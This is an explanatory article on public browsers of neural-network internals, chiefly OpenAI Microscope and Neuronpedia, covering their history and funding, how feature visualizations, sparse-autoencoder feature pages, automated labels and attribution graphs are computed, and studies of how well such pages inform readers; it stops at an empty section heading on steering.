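# Public Browsers of Neural Network Internals, from OpenAI Microscope to Neuronpedia

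## What public browsers of model internals are and what they open to outsiders

A public browser of model internals is a website where anyone can look up a part of a neural network, see which inputs make it respond, and share a link to it. OpenAI opened Microscope, a browser for image-recognition networks, in April 2020. Neuronpedia, which the engineer Johnny Lin started in 2023, covers language models and is now the best-known site of this kind. Both support interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The hope is that people outside the lab that made a claim can check it and build on it. Whether they do depends partly on what a site lets visitors do, which varies between sites and, on Neuronpedia, between models.

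### Neurons, features and the difficulty of checking a claim

A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, does simple arithmetic on them and outputs one number, its activation on that input. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, points out in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but still do not understand why it results in the behaviour they see. One way to study a network is to ask what a single neuron responds to. OpenAI gives an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that much early work studied. A researcher might propose that neuron 4c:447 is a car detector that combines a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237.

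Many neurons don't appear to stand for a single concept. The most famous case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is an image neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Most of the field came to believe that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so they represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron. If so, the single neuron is the wrong thing to look up. The alternative is to look for features, which are directions in a network's activations. Each feature is a particular combination of many neurons' outputs and is meant to stand for one concept. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. One feature that an SAE found in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language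 model, seems to stand for Star Wars and activates on a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine.

If someone published the claim about 4c:447, a sceptic would need the same network, code that records activations, a large collection of images and computing time to check it. The network would have to be the same version, and OpenAI complained in its announcement of Microscope that five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. Without these resources, the sceptic would have only the evidence that the claim's author chose to print. Ten photographs of cars would prove little if the author had left out photographs of cats that also activated the unit.

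The evidence can mislead even when nobody has selected it unfairly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" for two unrelated facts. One concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated explanation, a short label that a language model wrote from examples of its activity, does not mention John because it describes what activates the neuron, not what the neuron adds to the output. A reader could discover the neuron's effect on "John" by running the model, but not from the label alone.

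### OpenAI Microscope

Microscope was OpenAI's public browser for vision models. Its announcement gives the number of models as eight in the opening sentence and nine further down. InfoQ (2020) reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine, among them AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2. OpenAI called them "model organisms", by analogy with the few species that biologists study closely, and preferred to cover a few models in detail rather than many.

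The site showed each model as a graph of its layers. Opening a layer brought up hundreds of units, each with its own web address. For each unit, a visitor could see a feature visualization and the photographs from a dataset that activated the unit most strongly. A feature visualization is an image that a program optimizes from noise until it strongly activates the unit. InfoQ also mentions plots of how units respond to families of synthetic images.

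OpenAI gave three reasons for building Microscope. The first was to make visualizations faster to get. The models and the visualization library, Lucid, were already open, so anyone could make the same pictures, but doing so took minutes per neuron, and Microscope cut that to seconds. OpenAI credited the quick feedback with helping its own researchers notice unexpected features, such as detectors of the boundary between fine and coarse texture. The second reason was to make research easier to check. If a paper links to the neuron it discusses, readers can look at it immediately and know which version of the network the author meant. The third was to let people without powerful hardware take part, since visualizing whole networks could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. The only evidence in the announcement that Microscope achieves these aims is OpenAI's own experience using it.

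The collection grew after the launch. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) report porting CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text, to Microscope. CLIP suited the format well because OpenAI found most neurons in the version it studied readily interpretable with the same two tools, feature visualization and dataset examples.

It is unclear whether Microscope still works. OpenAI's announcement remains online with its links, but the site failed to open on one visit in late 2026. This may have been a temporary fault, and there is no known notice from OpenAI about closing or maintaining the site. The uncertainty is a problem because Microscope's main offer was a permanent place to refer to.

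Volunteers have meanwhile built similar pages, though none cites the loss of the original as the reason. In a master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) rebuilt and extended the idea for 2,560 neurons in one layer of CLIP. Each neuron is shown with the 100 ImageNet photographs that activate it most, a synthetic image, a nine-by-nine map of where in the picture it responds, and basic statistics. Akanksha Devkar maintains another browser, updated in August 2026, for 5,804 neurons of InceptionV1. It shows the top ten photographs for each neuron and the cropped region that activated it.

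Such projects show that an outsider can redo the work when the model is open, but they can be poorly maintained. The instructions for the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, a collection with the same layout as Bocini's browser, still have a placeholder where the owner's username belongs, and the preview of the full data crashes.

### From Neuroscope to Neuronpedia

Browsers for language models show text instead of images. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made an early one called Neuroscope, which lists the passages of text that activate each neuron most strongly. In May 2023 OpenAI published an interactive paper in which GPT-4, then its strongest model, explained neurons of the much older GPT-2. Willison noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that OpenAI also clustered the explanations by similarity and had GPT-4 name each cluster. Visitors could read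 the explanations, but testing them was harder. At least one outside user complained that OpenAI had supplied recorded activations, when a working demonstration on a model of the user's choice would have been far more transparent.

According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code, Neuroscope's data and informal advice from William Saunders. It soon became a game in which players saw one neuron at a time, with its top activating examples as clues, and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. A language model then scored each new explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Each scoring cost about 24 cents, which Lin at first paid personally, so players had a daily limit.

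The game collected more than 10,000 explanations from users, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. That is a respectable result for volunteers, but it probably overstates their ability, because players could see the existing explanation before they wrote and had little reason to write unless they thought they could beat it. An explanation can also score high and still be incomplete.

Several early players objected that neurons were the wrong unit, a risk Lin had listed at the launch. Lin, however, dropped the game because it helped with only one part of one research question. In early 2024, Neuronpedia retired the game and turned to SAE features under the direction of Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small. Bloom's SAEs alone had about 300,000 features, too many for any researcher to inspect without a database and a search function. The new site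 also ran the model and the SAE on its own servers, so visitors could type in a sentence and see whether a feature activated. Its makers considered this crucial because top activating examples can mislead.

A programming interface followed in March 2024, letting other people's software query the site directly. On March 31, 2025, Lin released the code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and similar units, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion recorded activations.

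By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed about 40 models, ranging from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M to Llama 3.3 70B and including recent releases from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Most of its growth in features has come from a few large donated sets. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, count more than 64 million features in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set for ten Gemma 3 models.

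Besides sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Neuronpedia now hosts attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt; natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written text; and a viewer for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The site is still maintained, and its blog, *The Residual Stream*, had a new post as recently as October 15, 2026.

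Researchers are again disputing, however, whether features or neurons are the better unit, which affects what a browser should index. A feature page describes part of a second network that only approximates the model, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons account for a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Cammarata, who contributed to Microscope while at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Goodfire has since opened a public atlas of neurons to accompany the paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the part of a Qwen model they tested, the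 model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

That figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same allowance for error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number it must keep per word or word fragment rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing one prediction through neuron pages would therefore have many more pages to open in a larger model, even if each page were easy to read.

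### What a visitor can do

People often call all these sites "open", but the word covers several different permissions. The weakest is to view a page that someone else has prepared. A link to that page lets two people be sure they are discussing the same neuron. Testing new input goes further, because visitors can choose their own sentences and look for counterexamples. Visitors who can rerun the method can recompute the page, perhaps with other data or settings, and those who can host a copy no longer depend on the original site.

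| | Microscope, as launched | Neuronpedia, open-weight model | Published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test new input | No, prepared images only | Yes, where the site runs the model | No |
| Rerun the method | Yes, with Lucid and the open models | Yes, with the weights and the released SAEs | No |
| Host a copy | OpenAI invited reuse of its images | Yes, code and data | The finished graphs at most |

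Neuronpedia's visitors can also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it runs, and watch how the output changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), a survey of such interfaces, treats inspecting versus editing as a basic distinction. The survey also finds that auditors and safety researchers have gained most from the tools so far. The general public, for whom Lin designed the game, now gets little attention.

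The last column of the table marks a limit that no website can remove, since outsiders need a model's weights to test explanations of how it works. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku and sells access to its output. In March 2025 Anthropic published interactive attribution graphs of Haiku, and anyone can open them, follow the connections and disagree with Anthropic's reading. But producing such a graph requires access to the model's internal activations and a sparse substitute network trained on them. Outsiders have neither, so they cannot confirm that the graph follows from the method, find out whether a slightly reworded prompt gives a different one, or switch off a feature to see whether the answer changes. Asking Haiku the same question checks its behaviour but does not test the explanation.

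Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets outsiders apply the method to open-weight models. The library generates attribution graphs, and an interface on Neuronpedia lets visitors enter their own prompts and change feature values. The first demonstrations used two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In January 2026 the library gained support for any model in a widely used open format, provided that the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. If a finding about Haiku reappears in Gemma, that is some evidence that the method picks up something real and that the mechanism is common, but it does not verify the original graph. If the finding does not reappear, the two models may simply differ.

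### Who pays for Neuronpedia and who supplies it

Neuronpedia lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund "and others" as its supporters. Decode Research runs the site and also develops SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, so one small group maintains both a common tool for producing features and the main site for viewing them. Most of the other listed supporters are philanthropic funds interested in AI safety.

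Anthropic is hard to classify because it both supports Neuronpedia and supplies work to it. Its first collaboration with the site was the 2025 circuit tracing interface, which Decode Research implemented, and several more followed in 2026. Of the nine releases featured on the home page in October 2026, five came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and two from Google DeepMind. OpenAI has also supplied work, which Neuronpedia's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* presented in April 2026 with a warning that it was not fully validated.

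None of this is evidence that a funder has shaped what the site displays, and there is some evidence against it. Neuronpedia was built around SAEs, yet it hosts the data of AxBench, a Stanford benchmark whose title states that even simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. A milder worry seems better founded, which is that laboratories decide which models and methods to give the site, and outsiders will mostly examine what is already there.

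Dependence on one site is a separate problem. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes Neuronpedia as the only application known to its authors that supports interactive exploration of neural representations. That description was already too strong in April 2026, because Bocini's browser existed, and Goodfire's atlas has since weakened it further. Still, no other site offers a comparable range of models and tools.

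The open-source release is a partial remedy. Anyone can run a private or public copy with their own model and data, or replace single components such as the server that runs the models. Researchers can also export their activations and explanations for import into other copies. If the main site closed, the recorded pages could survive wherever someone had kept the data. OpenAI has not clearly secured this for Microscope.

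A copy of Neuronpedia would need graphics processors for live testing and steering, and those are expensive for the larger models. Lin warned at the release that the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented for others to use. Links in published papers would also break because they point to Neuronpedia's own address, so readers would have to look up each feature in the copy by its model, SAE and number.

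## How the pages are computed

The panels on a Microscope or Neuronpedia page come from different calculations, and two panels about the same unit can support different interpretations even when both panels are correct.

### A Microscope page

The synthetic image comes from feature visualization, a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out in *Feature Visualization*. OpenAI generated all of Microscope's images with Lucid, the library that grew out of their code. The program starts with an image of random noise, x, and measures the unit's activation on it, a(x). It then calculates the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for each pixel, how much a small change would raise the activation. Finally it moves every pixel a little way in that direction:

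x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. Repeating the step many times is called gradient ascent. Each step changes only the picture, not the network's weights.

In this bare form, the method produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. To suppress the noise, before every step Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again, so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. They also run the ascent on the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels, which reduces the noise further. Most images in their article took 2,560 steps. A feature visualization therefore depends on its makers' settings as well as on the network.

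Finding top activating examples is simpler. A program runs every photograph in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation and keeps the photographs with the highest values. These photographs can also contain things that often appear with whatever the unit detects. Optimization avoids that problem, but it usually gives a single extreme image, which may show only part of what the unit detects.

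Olah and colleagues give an example in which optimized images and photographs each helped to interpret the other. The optimized image for one unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images together, favouring differences between them. Some had no eyes, so fur texture looked like a better guess. The photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

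Synced (2020) also lists DeepDream images among Microscope's contents. These use the same gradient ascent on a whole layer, so they give an impression of what the layer responds to but not of what any one unit responds to.

### A Neuronpedia feature page

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, h, for every token. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, define a sparse autoencoder with two equations, which in simpler letters are:

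z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first equation encodes h as a list of feature activations, z. The matrix E has one row per feature, and multiplying it by h and adding b gives each feature a raw score. The function f sets negative scores to zero, and some versions also remove small positive ones. The resulting list z is often at least 32 times as long as h, but most of its entries are zero. The second equation decodes z into ĥ, an approximation of h, by multiplying each column of D by its feature's activation and adding the results together with c. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping the number of active features small.

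Each feature has two sets of weights. Its row of E determines when it activates, and its column of D, here called d, is the direction the feature adds to the model's activations. On a feature page, the top activating examples depend on the row of E, while the promoted tokens and steering depend on d.

Neuronpedia's page for feature 141630 in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B is typical. The feature is labeled "the concept of drift". To build the page, a program ran the model and the SAE on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, taken from two collections of chatbot conversations. The page gives the feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.004 percent. The feature therefore activated about 4,900 times, or between 4,300 and 5,500 given the rounding. When a feature has this many activations, its page shows only a small selection, with the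 strongest first.

The density describes the feature only on this text, and a collection of engineering papers or racing news might well give a different figure. The amount of text also matters, and it varies a lot between pages. One Neuronpedia page for the small model Pythia-70M draws on 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens in all. A feature as rare as the drift feature would activate only about 170 times in that text. Users choose the number of prompts in *SAEDashboard*, the Decode Research software that prepares data for Neuronpedia.

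To find the tokens that a feature promotes, the software multiplies d by the model's output matrix, U, which converts the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The page lists the ten tokens with the highest values in Ud and the ten with the lowest. For the drift feature, three of the top ten are "drifted", "drifts" and "driftwood". The other seven include a Hebrew letter, two Japanese characters and the fragment "thiab", none of which has an obvious link to drifting.

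Other features give much cleaner lists. For a feature in layer 40 of the same model, all ten top tokens on Neuronpedia mean "here", in Japanese, Spanish, English, Polish, Greek and Chinese, and the ten tokens it suppresses most all contain a colon. Depth may explain part of the contrast. The product Ud leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature's direction, and more layers follow layer 16 than layer 40.

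Live testing repeats the encoding step on a visitor's text. The server runs the model up to the feature's layer, and the SAE uses h to compute the feature's activation on each token. A visitor who suspects the drift feature responds only to physical drifting could try a sentence about a conversation that drifts off topic.

Steering uses the direction to change the model's output. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the default method replaces h with h + sd while the model generates text, where s is a strength that the visitor sets with a slider. The site shows the ordinary and steered replies side by side. Choosing the strength takes some trial and error, because too small a value has no visible effect and too large a value ruins the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically.

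A negative strength subtracts a fixed amount of the feature, so if the feature was inactive, it pushes the model in the opposite direction. The site's guide describes this as removing the feature, which is slightly misleading. A second method on the site multiplies the part of h along d by the strength and leaves the rest unchanged, so a strength of zero comes closer to removal. A third method sets a maximum for the part along d.

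### Automated explanations and their scores

Language models write almost all the labels on Neuronpedia, and what they write depends heavily on which evidence about a feature they receive.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers" under the site's older method. Claude received passages in which the feature was active, with the activation of each token. Lin's new method adds a list of the tokens that come immediately after the strongest activations. For this feature, every token on the list was "8", and the new label was "say 8". The new label describes what the model is about to write rather than where the feature activates. The promoted tokens would not have helped, since they had nothing to do with the number 8.

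The older method had explained another feature as a mixture of places, political words and code. The new method also supplies the feature's top promoted tokens, which were all cities, and the label became "cities". Lin warns that a method based on short lists of tokens may miss patterns that span longer passages, although no clear case had emerged by June 2025.

The labeling instructions can matter as much as the evidence. For an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, Neuronpedia's existing methods returned labels such as "snippets of code", which are true of everything the model processes. A method written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Negative activations also carry meaning in this model, so the site labels them separately. One neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted".

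Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes the later method that produced the drift label. The method gives the labelling model 24 tokens of text around each of the strongest activations, along with the ten tokens the feature promotes most. For another feature of Gemma 3 27B, the site mistakenly published the labelling model's entire working as the label, hundreds of words that break off before reaching an answer. That working lists ten top tokens, four of which are "locked", so the labelling model probably received ten passages. If the drift feature was labelled the same way, its label rests on about ten of some 4,900 activations. The error also suggests that nobody checks every label before it appears.

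Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the OpenAI team that had GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, introduced simulation, a way to score labels. A second language model, the simulator, receives the label and some text and predicts an activation for each token without access to the real ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. Neuronpedia shows scores on a scale up to 100.

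Simulation tends to favour labels that are too broad, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", but its label is "the word stop". A sample of 100 tokens contains "stop" five times, four of them after "don't". The simulator predicts equal activation on all five, and the correlation is 0.89. In another 100-token sample, where "stop" appears 20 times and only four follow "don't", the same label scores 0.41. Texts chosen because they activate the feature look more like the first sample, so omitting "don't" from the label lowers its score very little.

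EleutherAI's alternatives use yes-or-no answers from the scoring model, which take less compute than a prediction for every token. In one version, detection, the model classifies whole passages by whether they activate the feature. In another, which Neuronpedia documents as *eleuther_fuzz*, certain tokens in each passage are highlighted and the model predicts whether those tokens should activate the feature. The test uses 100 passages in which the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 in which it is not. The score is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing gives about 0.5. Because weak activations count as much as strong ones, the test is harder for a label written from the top examples.

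Many labels have no score, so visitors have to judge them against the examples. The pages for the "here" feature and the Pythia-70M feature, for instance, both show "No Scores".

### Attribution graphs

A feature page covers one feature, while an attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an answer. Neuronpedia generates its graphs with circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues' open-source version of Anthropic's method.

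The first step is to replace the parts of the model that are hardest to follow, the MLPs. An MLP is a block of neurons in each layer that processes every token separately. A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. Some transcoders imitate the MLP of a single layer. Cross-layer transcoders also contribute to the predicted output of later layers, which makes the graphs sparser but training harder.

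The second step deals with attention, which moves information between tokens. The library runs the model once on the prompt, records how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and holds those values fixed. It does the same with the scaling factors that the model applies between blocks. With all of this fixed, the raw score of any feature t is a plain sum over everything that came before it:

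score of t = Σ zₛwₛₜ + constant

Each s is an earlier feature or an input token, zₛ is its activation, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection from s to t. The term zₛwₛₜ is the direct effect of s on t, which is the weight of the arrow from s to t in the graph. One backward pass through the model computes the direct effects of all earlier nodes on t. Transcoders only approximate the MLP, so the library adds error nodes to the sum, which hold the difference between the real output and the approximation.

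The full graph is too dense to read, so the third step is to prune it. The user chooses how much of the total influence on the output to keep, for example 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for arrows, and the library drops the weakest nodes and arrows. People then open the feature pages for the remaining nodes, label the nodes and group those that seem to do the same job, still mostly by hand.

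Hanna and colleagues tested the library on a prompt that Anthropic had used with its own models, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B correctly completes with "Austin". The graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model first computes the state and then its capital. In the version they share on Neuronpedia, a group called "capital cities / say a capital city" includes the feature that Lin's method labelled "cities".

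They then tested this reading by changing the features. They took a group of California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 percent to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent. This is good evidence that the features carry information about the state and that the model uses it. But the changes were far larger than anything in normal operation, so they do not establish how much the usual answer depends on this route.

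The graph shows that information moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas", because the method takes the attention pattern as given. The error nodes are unexplained, and Hanna and colleagues caution that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from these nodes. Each graph covers a single prediction, and no one yet knows how to merge many of them into an account of how a model handles a whole kind of task.

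In April 2026, Neuronpedia extended its graphs to cover attention. The research group OpenMOSS trained sparse replacements for both the attention layers and the MLPs, and the site can now draw graphs that include both for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Triangular nodes represent attention features. Selecting one shows the pairs of features that contributed most to one token attending to another. The release includes a new version of the Dallas graph with these nodes.

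### Whether the software reads the model correctly

All these calculations depend on the software reading numbers from the right place in the model. If it read h from just before a block instead of just after it, a feature page could look normal and still be wrong. Models also differ in their internal layout, so code that works for one may give wrong results on another without raising an error.

Neuronpedia now runs its models on its own software, interp-engine, which Lin released as open source in August (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). The software defines 34 standard points where researchers can read or change activations, and the points have the same names in every model. Lin's team compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. The team found several incorrect outputs in other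 engines and helped correct them. Some researchers had presumably been working with wrong readings until then. The comparison scripts are public, so anyone can rerun them, though they would miss an error shared by all the programs.

The validation applies most directly to live tests, steering and new graphs, because stored examples may predate interp-engine. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* gives December 2025 as the release date of the set that contains the drift feature. That is eight months before interp-engine came out, so other software probably produced the set's recorded activations. Visitors can check a recorded activation by pasting the passage into the test box, with enough of the preceding text to recreate the context, and comparing the two values.

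## Controlled tests of what readers can learn from the pages

A page can report every activation correctly and still mislead readers about a neuron or feature. Researchers have tested several of the displays separately, mostly by checking whether someone who has seen a display can predict how the neuron or feature will respond to a new input.

### Photographs and optimized images

A Microscope page shows two kinds of picture, optimized images and photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2021) compared how well each kind helps people predict a unit's response. Both helped, but photographs helped more. This might seem surprising, because the program that makes an optimized image adds only what raises the unit's activation.

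Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The models ranged from InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They picked 84 units at random from each model. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, either all photographs or all optimized images. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. At least 63 people per model passed the quality checks, and 30 people judged each unit.

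With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. They did worse with optimized images on every model where the team tried them. Neither a larger model nor more training data made units easier to read, and the newest designs scored slightly below InceptionV1. These results seem to conflict with Cammarata's recent claim that newer architectures have made the late layers of vision models readable.

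The 80 percent comes from the easiest version of the task, where the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With optimized images it fell nearly to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 photographs do, so participants were failing on fairly strong responses. A unit's score on the easy task did little to predict how far it would fall on the harder ones.

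Photographs that activate the unit moderately may do so for a different reason than those that activate it most strongly, which would make the harder task unfair. The team looked for a separate cluster of high activations and found a single smooth distribution. This makes a different reason less likely but does not rule it out, since two causes can produce overlapping activations.

These results suggest that the photographs on a Microscope page are more informative than the optimized image, though the optimized image can still suggest a hypothesis to check. The results give little support to any claim about the unit's everyday behaviour. The trials also differed from real use because participants were paid crowd workers who saw one kind of picture at a time, whereas a Microscope visitor could compare both and might know the network well. But the participants had the advantage of seeing the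 least activating images for contrast.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing each of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that price, a browser could have shown a measured readability score beside every unit of its best-known model.

### Why top examples change with the text

For language models, the evidence also depends on which text the program searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early Google language model, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset could suggest a clear concept, while those in another dataset suggested a different one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, mention polysemantic neurons as a possible explanation.

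This can happen because a list of top examples shows only the strongest cause of activation in the searched text. A neuron might reach 9 on song lyrics, 6 on contracts and 3 on recipes. In a collection that contains all three, lyrics fill the top ten, even if contracts account for most of the neuron's activity. If the lyrics are removed, contracts fill the list, which looks just as consistent. Both lists are accurate, but a reader of either one would probably conclude that the neuron has a single meaning.

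Searching more text does not solve the problem, because a larger collection contains more lyrics with extreme activations, which push the contracts further down. Showing passages from the whole activation range, as the highlighted-token test of labels already does, would help more.

This dependence on the dataset matters most to people who want to use a browser for safety work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one reason for studying model internals was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Such situations are likely to be rare or missing in the text behind a page. For instance, the chatbot conversations behind Neuronpedia's drift page offer little evidence about other kinds of prompt.

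Measures of a neuron's selectivity can also depend on the text. Some recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. inneratom-ai found that the neurons in these groups look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the text first. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

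Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in that Qwen model have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If this holds widely, a page that ignores weak activations loses less than the image experiments suggest. But for a neuron on the drift page, the top 3 percent of the 122 million tokens is about 3.7 million tokens, and ten passages cover almost none of them. A page that lists only the highest activations would also leave out the bottom 3 percent.

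### Labels and what a neuron adds to the output

The automated explanations have had a mixed record. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested those that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It checked whether each neuron activated on text that fitted its explanation and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even for the explanations with the highest confidence, error rates were high and interventions had little or no effect. The tests were possible only because OpenAI had published the explanations and GPT-2 XL's weights were open.

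In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and found that labels for their features scored about as well as labels for a trained model's features. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly. A high score therefore cannot show that the model learned the feature or uses it. Visitors could learn more from a score if the page also gave a random network's score for comparison.

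Two studies from November 2026 reach more hopeful conclusions about neurons, largely because they also examine what a neuron does to the model's output. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, instead of asking a model to label a batch of passages. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a judge could pick out the passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones without knowing whether the neuron also activates on Utah.

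Their simulation test is more demanding. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and the team measured how much of that damage they could undo with activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, the predicted values undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons rather than a coincidence in the examples. However, all of these results come from one model. inneratom-ai had also announced a test of Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function, but had not published it by late November.

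Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic's fellowship programme, focused on the output of neurons. A neuron with activation a adds aw to the model's running activations, where w is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to that neuron. Many different inputs can change a, but the neuron can only shift the running activations along w or in the opposite direction. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

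Their "John" neuron looks different depending on whether a reader sees the text that activates it or its effect on the output. Text about a password-cracking tool and text about the Gospel both activate it, and a reader who sees only these examples might call the neuron polysemantic because they have little in common. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", which its label doesn't mention.

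This neuron is even harder to read from a standard page because it promotes "John" when its activation is negative, and so adds a multiple of −w. A token list calculated from w should therefore show "John" among the suppressed tokens, if it lists it at all. A list of passages that starts with the highest activations would also start at the wrong end. Neuronpedia's separate labels for negative activations in OpenAI's Python model are a sensible solution, and other neuron pages probably need them too.

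These results became more relevant to Neuronpedia on November 9, 2026, when it announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. Explanations that describe only what activates a neuron would have the same gap as the "John" label. Even a good page for one neuron will often cover only part of a mechanism. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

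The 2026 results do not refute Huang and colleagues, because they concern newer models and descriptions that researchers produced differently, with more attention to effects. Many browser labels are still written from top activating passages, and those labels remain open to the 2023 criticism.

### Steering with a labelled feature

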